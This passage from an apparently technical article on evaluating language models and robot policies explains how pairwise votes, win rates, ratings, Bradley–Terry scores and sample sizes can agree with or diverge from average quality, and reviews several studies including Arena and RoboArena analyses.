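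Hsee argues that joint evaluation is better for finding out which option is objectively superior, and that separate evaluation is better for predicting how much people will enjoy the option they get, because they usually have only one. A company choosing between two tax assistants should let experts compare their answers side by side. To find out how satisfied its customers will be, it should give each assistant to a different group of customers.

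### Asking for the probability that one system is better

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose a third kind of question, which they call system-level probabilistic assessment. Judges read several outputs from both systems and estimate the probability that one system is better than the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Recruit judges who represent the people whose preferences matter, and draw a set of prompts. Give each judge one output from each system for every prompt.

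2. Ask each judge for the percentage chance, from 0 to 100, that system X is better than system Y at the task.

3. As an optional check, also ask for the chance that Y is better than X, and apply the 110% limit from the DALL-E experiment.

4. Average the remaining answers to the first question, and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from 50% by more than chance would explain.

The consistency check catches only one kind of mistake. It fails a judge who says 80% both ways but passes one who says 20% both ways.

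Suppose 20 judges each read five outputs from the erratic system and five from the steady one. Seven see no failure and put the chance that the erratic system is better at 75%. Eight see one failure and say 45%, and five see two or more and say 15%. The average is 48%, with a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, so the judges show no clear preference. If each judge had instead voted on one pair of outputs, the erratic system would have won about 16 of the 20 votes. Showing each judge five outputs from each system removes this misleading lead, but the evaluator still can't tell that the steady system has the higher average.

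A 5% significance level limits how often a test would report a difference between two systems that people like equally. It doesn't give the probability that one system is better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a common mistake when they write that a significant result at this level allows the conclusion that X is better with at least 95% probability.

#### The GPT-3 story experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the method on stories by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020: Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest. Each of 90 judges received five prompts. Every prompt came with one story by each model and one by a person, and the judges did not know which writer was human. They rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also estimated the probability that one writer was better than another.

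The researchers expected judges to prefer each model to the next smaller one. Based on earlier research, they also expected judges to prefer the human stories to Ada's but to have no preference between the human stories and Davinci's. The table shows the results, with p-values adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Comparison | Expected result | Average probability that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
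|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and human | Human better | 42.0% (p < 0.10) | −0.82 (p < 0.01) |
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 68.8% (p < 0.01) | +0.64 (p < 0.01) |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63.0% (p < 0.01) | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 57.5% (p < 0.01) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Human and Davinci | No preference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 (p < 0.10) |

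Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the probabilities recovered all five expected results and the ratings only two. That count depends on treating p-values below 0.10 as significant. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, the probabilities recover four and the ratings three, because the probabilities no longer show that people preferred the human stories to Ada's, and the ratings no longer show a preference for Davinci over the human writers.

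The fifth expected result is also weak evidence for either method. A test can fail to find a preference because none exists or because the data are too noisy.

The expected order was an assumption. Larger GPT-3 models generally wrote better, but nobody had independently established that these judges should prefer one to another on these prompts. The judges also gave the human writers only a 58% chance of being better than Ada, but gave Babbage a 69% chance. This is odd, because if judges liked the human stories about as much as Davinci's, and each model more than the next smaller one, the gap between the human writers and Ada should be among the largest.

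Ratings pointed in the expected direction for all three comparisons between models, but two of the differences weren't significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky attribute this to distorted ratings rather than too little data, because they calculate that their tests had a nearly 100% chance of detecting effects of the observed size. However, a test that powerful would have found the observed differences significant, so the calculation can't rule out noise as the explanation.

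#### What a probability leaves out

A probability of 90% can mean that a judge is almost certain of a tiny advantage, so it doesn't show that one system is much better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their method can't measure the size of a preference, which a company would need to know before paying more for the better system.

The average can also hide disagreement. Twenty judges who all say 50% produce the same average as ten who say 95% and ten who say 5%. In the second case, the two groups may want different things from the system or may have seen different numbers of failures, so an evaluator should report the individual answers along with the average.

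The method lets judges decide how much failures matter. That makes it suitable for stories, where no formula can determine how to weigh a few brilliant outputs against a few bad ones. But the judges' probabilities will then reflect any biases they have, such as discounting the worse output in each pair. If judges also rated the individual outputs, an evaluator could check whether each judge's verdict is consistent with that judge's own ratings.

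### Comparing groups of outputs

Some qualities can be judged only across a group of outputs. If a user asks for a random number from 0 to 9, a 3 is no better than a 5, but a system that answers 7 almost every time does the job badly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* to argue for comparing groups of outputs. They also mention image generators that nearly always draw software engineers as men, a bias that no single picture would reveal.

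They apply the idea to training by showing a model a group of preferred outputs and a group of rejected ones, whereas common methods show it one of each. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to pick random numbers. The version trained on groups spread its choices more evenly than the version trained on single outputs for 80% or 95% of test prompts, depending on the training method.

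Comparing groups of outputs can also help with judging ordinary quality. Wang and colleagues note that if one system has a higher average than another, the chance that its group has the higher total tends to rise with group size and approaches 100% for very large groups. But a larger group can sometimes lower that chance. In the running example, a perfect judge picks the steady system 67% of the time with five outputs from each system but 62% with ten.

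Wang and colleagues tested this advantage with two Llama models. They labeled all answers from the 70B model as better than those from the 8B model, which is true on average but wrong for some pairs. With these labels, training on groups of two or three answers worked better than training on single answers. When GPT-4o judged each comparison instead, groups had no clear advantage. Groups therefore seem to help mainly when individual labels are unreliable. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) extends the idea with a proof that, under its assumptions, using more accepted and rejected answers reduces bias towards irrelevant features such as length.

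People didn't compare groups in any of these experiments, so the results don't show how well human judges would do it. For a quality such as variety, the evaluator has to show judges the whole group and ask about it directly. For average quality, ratings of the individual outputs are more useful, because a single vote between two groups of five doesn't record how much better the winning group was.

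### Rankings that leave some systems unranked

An evaluator can also collect several measures of each output and decline to merge them into one score. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, do this with generalized stochastic dominance, which extends the dominance between systems described earlier to several measures at once. System S dominates system T if

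E[u(S)] ≥ E[u(T)] for every compatible utility function u

Here E is the average over prompts. A utility function is compatible if it never gives a higher value to an output that is worse on every measure, and if it reflects the size of differences on measures where size is meaningful. For a rating from 1 to 5, only the order counts, so there is no need to assume equal steps. The result is a "front", the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates. Systems on the front are not ranked against each other.

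Garces Arias and colleagues took 50 text openings from Wikipedia and news articles and compared the human continuations with those of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, under five methods of choosing tokens. Each text received an automatic score and ratings from two of the researchers, who didn't know its source. The human texts had the highest average on all three measures, and they were on the front in the statistical test.

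That conclusion is fragile, because it holds statistically only if at most one of the 50 prompts comes from a different population than the rest. The study also used only one continuation per method for each prompt, so it couldn't separate variation between runs from differences between prompts.

Checking for dominance is useful when a higher average is not a good reason to pick a winner. On the five-star scale, the erratic system averages 3.4 and the steady one 3, but neither dominates, because the erratic system gets both the highest and the lowest ratings. An evaluator would keep both on the front and choose between them based on how the system will be used.

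But dominance can't correct wrong ratings. In the rounding example, one system always gets a 4 and the other gets a 3 or a 4, so the first dominates according to the ratings, even though its outputs are worth less on average.

### Which format suits which purpose

An evaluator may need more than one format, such as ratings to calculate the average and a separate check for failures. The table assumes that judges see randomly drawn outputs.

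| Purpose | Suitable format | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which of two particular outputs people prefer | Pairwise vote, with a tie option | Doesn't record the size of the difference |
| Estimate average quality, or the best or worst of several outputs | Rating of each output from 0 to 100, with shared examples of very good and very bad work | Judges may still use the scale differently |
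| Predict how satisfied users of one system will be | Separate ratings from different groups of users | People may miss faults that a comparison would reveal |
| Choose a system for open-ended work such as fiction | Probability that one system is better, after at least five outputs from each | Depends on how judges weigh failures |
| Compare variety or bias | Comparison of whole groups of outputs | Little evidence on how well people do this |
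| Compare several qualities without agreed weights | Dominance-based front | May not produce a single winner |
| Find rare, serious failures | Check of every output, with a count of failures | Needs many outputs and a reliable check |

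## What a win rate measures, and when it ranks the worse system first

A win rate measures how often a random output from one system beats a random output from another. People often read it as a measure of how much better one system is, but it differs from the gap between the systems' average quality, and the system with the higher win rate sometimes has the lower average.

### The chance that one output beats another

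Suppose a judge perceives quality without error. Let Q_X and Q_Y be the quality of one random output from system X and one from system Y, for the same prompt. If a tie counts as half a win, X's win rate over many votes approaches

W = P(Q_X > Q_Y) + ½ P(Q_X = Q_Y)

The gap between the averages is E[Q_X] − E[Q_Y], where E is the average over all possible outputs. It depends on how much the two outputs differ in quality, while W depends only on which one is better.

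*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines the target win rate for a set of prompts as the average of the win rates on each prompt, weighted by how much that prompt should count. If a system wins 90% of votes on one prompt and 60% on another, its win rate is 75% when the prompts count equally. If the first prompt makes up 10% of requests and the second makes up the rest, the win rate is 63%, although neither system has changed.

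The win rate has a simple formula when the two qualities are independent and follow bell curves with means μ_X and μ_Y and standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y. The difference Q_X − Q_Y then follows a bell curve too, with mean μ_X − μ_Y and variance σ_X² + σ_Y². X wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(X beats Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The last column of the table converts each win rate to Arena's scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

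| Gap between averages | Standard deviation of each system | Win rate of the better system | Lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 427 |
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 200 |
| 1 | 3 | 59% | 66 |
| 3 | 3 | 76% | 200 |

The better system wins in every row, but the size of its lead is a poor measure of the gap in quality. The same one-point improvement in quality can produce a large lead when the systems' outputs are consistent and a small one when they vary widely. A 200-point lead can reflect a quality gap of one point or three.

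Judges' errors shrink the lead in the same way. If a judge's impression of each output is off by a random amount with standard deviation τ, the variance under the square root grows by 2τ². When the gap and all the standard deviations are 1, these errors lower the win rate from 76% to 69%.

### How skewed quality reverses the order

Leaving ties aside, a system wins most of the votes if the median difference between paired outputs is in its favor, and has the higher average quality if the mean difference is. When the two systems' qualities are independent and follow bell curves, the median and mean differences are equal, so both measures give the same ranking. When the qualities are skewed, the median and mean differences can have opposite signs. In the running example, the median difference is +1 in the erratic system's favor but the mean difference is −0.4, so it wins most of the votes despite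 having the lower average quality.

At any failure rate between about 14% and 50%, not just the 20% in the example, the erratic system wins most votes despite having the lower average. If it fails with probability f, its average is 7(1 − f), which is below the other system's 6 when f is above 1/7, or about 14%. It still wins most votes as long as f is below 50%.

Votes favor whichever system is usually better, even if only by a little, so they can also favor the less variable system. Suppose an image generator scores 5 on 80% of its outputs and 10 on the rest, for an average of 6. It loses 80% of votes to a generator that always scores 5.5.

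The mean and median of any distribution are at most one standard deviation apart, so votes and averages must rank two systems in the same order if the gap between the averages is larger than the standard deviation of the difference. In the running example, the gap is 0.4, well below the standard deviation of 2.8, so a reversal is possible. An evaluator who has ratings for a sample of outputs can make the same check.

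Pass-or-fail tasks can't produce a reversal at all. If X succeeds with probability p_X and Y with probability p_Y, and ties count as half a win, then

W = ½ + (p_X − p_Y)/2

A system that passes 80% of the time wins 55% of votes against one that passes 70%. When outputs can only pass or fail, the win rate always ranks the better system first. It can rank the worse system first only if outputs have at least three levels of quality, such as very good, good and useless.

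#### What response times can add

Economists face a similar problem when they infer people's preferences from choices that vary. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the random part of each choice. If that part is symmetric, choosing x over y more than half the time implies that x is worth more on average, but if it is asymmetric, people can choose x more often even though it is worth less on average.

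They propose using response times, because people usually decide faster when two options are far apart. For the running example, let F_S(t) be the share of votes for the steady system that judges cast within t seconds, and F_E(t) the same share for the erratic system. The evaluator may conclude that the erratic system is at least as good on average if

F_S(t) ≤ (0.8/0.2) × F_E(t) for every t

Suppose judges need 20 seconds to choose between a 7 and a 6 but only five seconds to reject a 0. After ten seconds, they have cast every vote the steady system will get and none for the erratic one. The condition fails, so the 80% win rate doesn't establish that the erratic system is better. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did not study AI outputs, and the time judges spend reading a long answer could easily obscure how long they take to decide.

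### A wrong ranking that more votes cannot correct

A reversal between two systems can also distort a ranking of three or more. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with three robot policies (programs that control a robot). Each attempt at a task earns partial credit between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. The policy with the higher score wins the vote, and ties are broken at random.

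| Policy | Score | Average | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 30% of attempts, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | – | 30% | 30% |
| B | 1 in 70% of attempts, otherwise 0 | 0.70 | 70% | – | 70% |
| C | 0.8 or 0.9, equally often | 0.85 | 70% | 30% | – |

C has the highest average score. But B beats it whenever B succeeds, because even a 0.9 loses to a 1. If each pair gets the same number of votes, B wins 70% of its votes overall, C wins 50% and A wins 30%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.58 for B, 0 for C and −0.58 for A, which puts B 100 Arena points ahead of C.

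Collecting more votes doesn't correct this ranking. When Badithela and colleagues added confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the votes, confidence in the wrong order still increased as the data grew. They also tried a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for differences between tasks. On sets of 1,000 comparisons, it put the policies in the wrong order in five of six simulations and gave no conclusive order in the sixth. Comparing average scores directly gave the right order.

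The correct ranking depends on what partial credit is worth, but the vote ranking matches neither the order by average credit nor the order by finished tasks. If only finished tasks have value, policy B is the best and the vote ranking correctly puts it first. However, it wrongly places C, which never finishes a task, above A, which finishes 30% of the time.

### Vote scores and measured scores for real robots

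RoboArena, a crowdsourced benchmark for robot policies, collects both scores for task progress and pairwise votes, so we can use it to look for reversals in real data. The table shows 11 of the 15 policies that Badithela and colleagues analyzed, ordered by vote score. The vote scores come from a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties.

| Policy | Vote score | Average progress | Comparisons |
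|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Zero | 1.23 ± 0.31 | 0.606 | 58 |
| π0.5 | 0.64 ± 0.14 | 0.476 | 564 |
| π0-FAST | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.455 | 739 |
| FB-195k | 0.43 ± 0.74 | 0.479 | 8 |
| PG-FSQ | 0.28 ± 0.13 | 0.418 | 762 |
| PG-Diff | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 0.404 | 751 |
| PG-FAST-Spec | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0.429 | 953 |
| PG-FAST | 0.18 ± 0.13 | 0.432 | 951 |
| π0 | −0.14 ± 0.13 | 0.351 | 1,009 |
| FB-285k | −0.14 ± 0.61 | 0.442 | 12 |
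| PG-Bin | −3.53 ± 0.23 | 0.047 | 629 |

The two rankings differ most on FB-285k, which is 13th of the 15 by votes and fifth by average progress. It has only 12 comparisons, so neither rank is very reliable. FB-195k, which is fourth by votes, has only eight comparisons.

The two orders are similar for the eight policies with more than 500 comparisons each. The orders differ on five of the 28 possible pairs, all among the four policies whose names begin with PG-F or PG-D. Those four have averages between 0.404 and 0.432, and their vote scores differ by less than the margins of error. AnyRank, the researchers' own test of average progress, could not separate them even with all the data.

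A clearer error appeared in a smaller set of four policies, where votes put PG-Diff ahead of π0-FAST after 1,200 attempts. AnyRank, which can test the averages as attempts come in, later found at a 90% confidence level that π0-FAST was better. Votes also put π0-FAST first in a larger set with seven policies and 5,106 attempts, so the early error looks like chance in a small sample rather than a reversal that more votes would reinforce.

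RoboArena thus doesn't show that variance reverses rankings in practice. It also can't rule this out, because people may vote on things the progress score leaves out, such as how smoothly a robot moves. But the data suggest little reason to use votes where a good score exists. Running two policies once each takes about the same effort whether people record one vote or two scores. In simulations where votes followed the scores, Badithela and colleagues found that ranking policies by average score was as accurate as ranking them by votes.

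### Systems that beat each other in a circle

Sometimes no ranking can reproduce the votes. Suppose three systems produce outputs of these qualities, each a third of the time:

| System | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings (56%), B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Mathematicians call dice with these numbers non-transitive. Unlike the people who chose in circles in the experiment by Tsetsos and colleagues, the judge here makes no mistakes and discounts nothing, so the circle comes entirely from how each system's quality varies.

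With equal numbers of votes for each pair, Bradley–Terry gives all three systems the same score. That matches their equal averages but predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. With unequal numbers, the ranking depends on how often each pair is compared. If a site never pairs C with A, the fitted scores put A first, B second and C last, and predict that A would beat C in 61% of votes, when C would actually win 56%.

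*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found circular verdicts when a model judge compared language models in groups of three, whether the models were close in strength or far apart. The judge's inconsistency may have caused some of them. Circular verdicts seem to matter little in human votes on Arena. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested statistical models that allow for circular wins, which predicted new votes hardly any better than Bradley–Terry did.

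### Why votes between related models are more lopsided

Bakshi and colleagues found another way Arena's votes depart from Bradley–Terry. They analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes between them, excluding ties. Their results against the same other opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

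To measure this, the researchers added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

logit P(i beats j) = k (s_i − s_j)

They set k to 1 for models from different laboratories and estimated it for three kinds of related models. When k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

| Relationship | k | 95% interval | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 0.47 |
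| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 0.37 |
| Other models from the same laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 0.20 |

The last column reflects one possible explanation. A model's appeal varies around its average, depending on the prompt and the voter. Two versions of one model probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so they tend to do well or badly together. This shared variation cancels out in a direct comparison, which makes a small difference in average quality easier to see.

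In the bell-curve formula, a correlation ρ between the two qualities changes the variance of their difference to σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y. With a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1, the better system wins 76% of votes if the qualities are independent and 84% if ρ is 0.5. If all models vary equally and unrelated models have a correlation of ρ₀, the multiplier is

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

The correlations in the table assume that ρ₀ is zero. They would be higher if unrelated models also shared some strengths, which is likely, since many train on similar data.

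The votes fit this explanation but can't prove it, because differences in taste between voters could produce the same pattern. The estimate for versions also rests on only 17 pairs of models, and it falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties. In a newer and much smaller set of votes from 2025, all three multipliers were again above 1, though none was precise enough to be convincing alone. Because the formula assumes that all models vary equally, the study didn't test the bell-curve formula's prediction that votes between two steady systems are more lopsided than votes between two erratic ones.

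Correcting for relatedness between models barely changed the leaderboard. Models moved by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the correction applied to few of them.

The problem matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, because the leaderboard scores make the two versions look more evenly matched than they are. Votes that compare the two versions directly solve this problem. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate between two related systems to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes there were.

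### Weighing one prompt against another

The reversals so far come from variation between a system's outputs, but differences between prompts can cause a similar problem even if each system always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Suppose system A corrects a dangerous medical error that system B makes on one prompt, while B has slightly better wording on two others. B wins two of the three votes, but if correcting the error is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, A is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that votes are the wrong kind of data for choosing between models.

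Votes are ordinal data, which record only an order. Cardinal data, such as prices, also record how large a difference is. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method based on ordinal data alone can always identify the model that a developer prefers. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt and the second is better on the other.

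2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers the first model overall, and the other prefers the second.

3. Both developers cast exactly the same votes, because each vote concerns a single prompt.

4. Any method that sees only the votes must recommend the same model to both developers, so it is wrong for one of them.

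The theorem doesn't imply that votes usually rank systems wrongly. A system that wins on every prompt ranks first whatever the weights. When the weights do matter, an evaluator can supply them from outside the votes, for example by counting medical prompts ten times. But weighting prompts doesn't help with variation within a single prompt, where a system may often win by a little and occasionally lose by a lot.

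Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and the people who gave them reported that naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than voting. The amounts can differ widely between comparisons that a vote would count equally, as one win each. In one comparison, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, and replacing it with a full answer was worth 6.34 on their scale. In another, replacing a chatty but accurate answer about nuclear families with a more formal one was worth 0.13.

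In the running example, suppose a judge would pay $1 for each extra point of quality. The erratic system's 7 is then worth $1 more than the steady system's 6, but its 0 is worth $6 less. On average, an output from the erratic system is worth $0.40 less than one from the steady system (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $6 = −$0.40). We can tell from these amounts, but not from the votes alone, that the steady system is better.

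The researchers tested this on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. People voted on each prompt, named an amount of money, and then said which model they preferred overall. A training method that used the amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method that used only votes. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method using amounts favored the preferred model 92% of the time and the method using votes 33%. Votes were therefore good enough in most cases, and the amounts helped in the minority where the value of each prompt mattered. However, nobody had to pay, and people often name different amounts when they aren't spending their own money.

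### Whether inconsistent votes reveal the size of a difference

Defenders of votes reply that votes may contain cardinal information, meaning how much better one output is than another, because judges make more mistakes when two outputs are close. If nearly everyone prefers one output, the difference is probably large, and if votes split evenly, it is probably small.

Suppose a judge compares two outputs that differ in quality by d and picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. A higher β means a more accurate judge.

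| β | Picks a 7 over a 6 | Picks a 6 over a 0 | Erratic system's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.8% | 59% |
| 0.44 | 61% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 77% | 49% |

Only the least accurate judge's votes put the steady system ahead. Errors make this judge's choices between a 7 and a 6 nearly random, while most votes still go against the zeros. But using inaccurate judges doesn't solve the problem, because no value of β in this example gives the steady system more than about 51.4% of the votes, and an evaluator would need thousands of votes to detect so small a lead.

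Repeated votes on the same two outputs are more informative. With β = 1, the log-odds for each pair equal the true difference in quality, which is 1 when a 7 faces a 6, and 6 when a 6 faces a 0. Weighting these differences by how often each pairing occurs gives 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, the correct gap. If the evaluator instead pools all the votes first, the erratic system's win rate of 59% gives log-odds of +0.34, which wrongly puts it ahead.

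Whitfill and Slocum note that preference data usually contain only one vote per pair of answers. Large differences in score also take many votes to measure, because a judge with β = 1 would choose the answer scored 0 over the one scored 6 only about once in 400 votes. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), the number of comparisons needed to fit scores this way can grow exponentially with the size of the largest score.

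Bradley–Terry also treats a lopsided vote as a sign that the difference between two answers is important, which may not be true. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and would also reject one with dangerous medical advice. Both votes would be nearly unanimous, so the model would treat correcting the spelling and removing the advice as equally large improvements.

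#### When users differ

Even unlimited votes may not be enough to rank systems correctly when users want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that a single vote count can hide large differences in how useful systems are.

Suppose 32% of users get a benefit of 1 from system A and nothing from system B. The other 68% get a benefit of 0.1 from B and nothing from A. Each user votes with β = 10, so the first group almost always chooses A, while the second chooses B 73% of the time. The votes split about 50–50, even though A's average benefit is 0.32 and B's is 0.07.

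Votes lose information about how much each user benefits because once a user is almost certain to vote for a system, a larger benefit barely changes the vote. A user who gains ten times as much from a system therefore doesn't get ten times the influence. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user casts one vote and there are many systems to choose from, no method of counting votes can guarantee more than a certain fraction of the best possible average benefit. That fraction is one fifth when benefits range from 0 to 1 and β is 10. When voters are accurate, a Bradley–Terry ranking can do about twice as badly as the best possible method.

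The result applies to Arena, whose users bring many different tasks. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be several times less useful on average than another model on the list. The ranking could also depend heavily on which models the site pairs most often. These worst cases are constructed to show what votes can't guarantee, and they aren't evidence that Arena's actual ranking is far off.

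### When a win rate is the right measure

In some uses, an output only has to beat its rival, and the margin doesn't matter. For example, an advertising agency might submit one slogan to a client who chooses between it and a rival's. If the rival's slogans always score 6, an agency using the erratic system wins the contract 80% of the time, despite the system's lower average.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make a more general case for win rates. They ask what an evaluation must look like if it relies only on preference data, and they set two conditions. If each system has only one possible output, the evaluation must rise with the probability that judges prefer that output. And it must weight outputs, prompts and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that only one kind of measure meets both conditions, the average of

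h(probability that judges prefer X's output to Y's)

over prompts and outputs, where h is any function that always increases. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate.

This is a good argument against measures that ignore how often a system produces each output, but a weaker one for the ordinary win rate, because the choice of h can decide the winner. With β = 1, the erratic system wins by 59% to 41% under the ordinary win rate. If h is the logit, the average is −0.4 and the steady system wins. Both measures meet the conditions, and preference data don't determine which one to use. The logit version also requires an estimate of the probability for each pair of outputs, which one vote per pair can't provide without further assumptions.

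Another defense is that quality may have no true numerical value. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that if people can only compare outputs, it isn't clear that any meaningful score exists beyond the order. On that view, it is meaningless to say that the steady system is better by 0.4 points, so the result of a vote can't be wrong for failing to reflect that margin. This is plausible for two poems, but much less plausible for a program that crashes or a reply that makes a company lose a customer, where the loss can be measured in time or money.

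Badithela and colleagues argue against using votes to compare robots, but they accept a similar distinction. In football, wins and losses are the main evidence of how good a team is, so a model such as Bradley–Terry is useful. In a race, the clock measures performance directly. They consider chatbots closer to football, because many different answers can satisfy the same request and nobody has a precise measure of an answer's quality.

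Votes and averages may also agree most of the time. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) compares language models using reward models, which are programs trained to score answers. The difference between two models' predicted average scores on a prompt predicted which would give the better answer as well as a classifier trained directly on comparisons did. It also predicted win rates accurately within categories of prompts. Reward models supplied both the scores and the winners, so the result is weak evidence of how often people's votes and ratings conflict.

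An evaluator can check whether win rate and average quality conflict by having judges rate both outputs after some of their votes. Suppose judges do this for 100 of 1,000 votes between the erratic and steady systems. The erratic system should win about 800 of the 1,000 votes, but its average rating in the sample should be about 5.6, compared with 6 for the steady system. The ratings would also show the reason, which is that the erratic system has about 80 narrow wins and 20 heavy losses in the sample.

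## How many prompts, outputs and judges are needed

Rating 100 pairs of outputs would usually show that the steady system is better. The erratic system's scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so its average over 100 outputs has a standard error (the typical distance from the true average) of 0.28. In about 8% of such samples, the erratic system would fail rarely enough to average above the steady system's 6. More prompts, more outputs per prompt or more judges can reduce this risk, but they don't help equally.

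### The error of an average score

Suppose an evaluator draws P prompts, generates K outputs for each and has J judges rate every output. If the random influences are independent, the average score has

variance = σ²_prompt/P + σ²_output/(PK) + σ²_judge/(PKJ)

Here σ²_prompt measures how much the system's average quality differs between prompts, σ²_output measures how much quality varies between runs of the same prompt, and σ²_judge measures how much ratings of the same output differ. The standard error is the square root of the total. The table uses variances of 4 for prompts, 9 for outputs and 4 for judges. The output variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 3, slightly more than the erratic system's.

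| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Judges per output | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.20 |

The middle three rows each use 500 ratings. Adding new prompts makes the average most precise because a larger P shrinks all three terms. Even unlimited outputs for the same 100 prompts leave a standard error of 0.20, because those prompts are still a random sample.

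The formula applies when a different judge gives each rating. If two people instead rate all 100 outputs, 50 each, and a quarter of the judge variance comes from some people being stricter than others, the standard error doubles to 0.81 because strictness averages out over only two people. With 20 people it is 0.46. When two systems are compared, differences in strictness cancel out if the same people rate both systems equally often.

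Repeated outputs help the evaluator divide the total variance into its parts. With one output per prompt and one judge, the evaluator sees only the total, 17. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to separate the parts. On their coding problems, even unlimited runs would have narrowed a model's confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Repetition would help more at temperatures above the 0.3 they used.

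Treating repeated runs as separate problems also gives the wrong margin of error. When Zhou and colleagues pooled five runs on each of 99 problems into 495 results, the interval was about half the correct width for predicting performance on new problems and about twice the correct width for describing performance on those 99 alone. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking of 16 models were too close to separate.

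The best number of outputs per prompt depends on costs. Adapting the formula that Zhou and colleagues use for code, with one judge per output, gives

K* = √[(σ²_output + σ²_judge)/σ²_prompt × (cost of a new prompt)/(cost of one more output)]

In the example, the ratio of variances is 13/4. If writing a prompt costs as much as generating and judging one output, K* is 1.8, so the evaluator should generate two outputs per prompt. If an expert has to write each prompt, and writing one costs 16 times as much as generating and judging an output, K* is about seven.

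More prompts of the same kind can't correct every error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between benchmarks and between scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Adding tasks averages out only the variation between tasks. A model that happens to suit one benchmark's style will still look better than it is after 10,000 tasks in that style.

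### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

If both systems answer the same prompts, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. The next table gives the standard error of the difference between two systems that each have the variances above. In the last column, the two systems' average quality per prompt has a correlation of 0.9 across prompts.

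| Design, for each system | Different prompts | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one output each | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 100 prompts, five outputs each | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 500 prompts, one output each | 0.26 | 0.23 |

When two systems answer the same prompts, comparing them on five outputs for each of 100 prompts is almost as good as using one output for each of 500 prompts, because most of the remaining noise comes from run-to-run variability and judge error. The usual advice to always add new prompts rather than more outputs per prompt is therefore much weaker for a comparison than for a single system's score.

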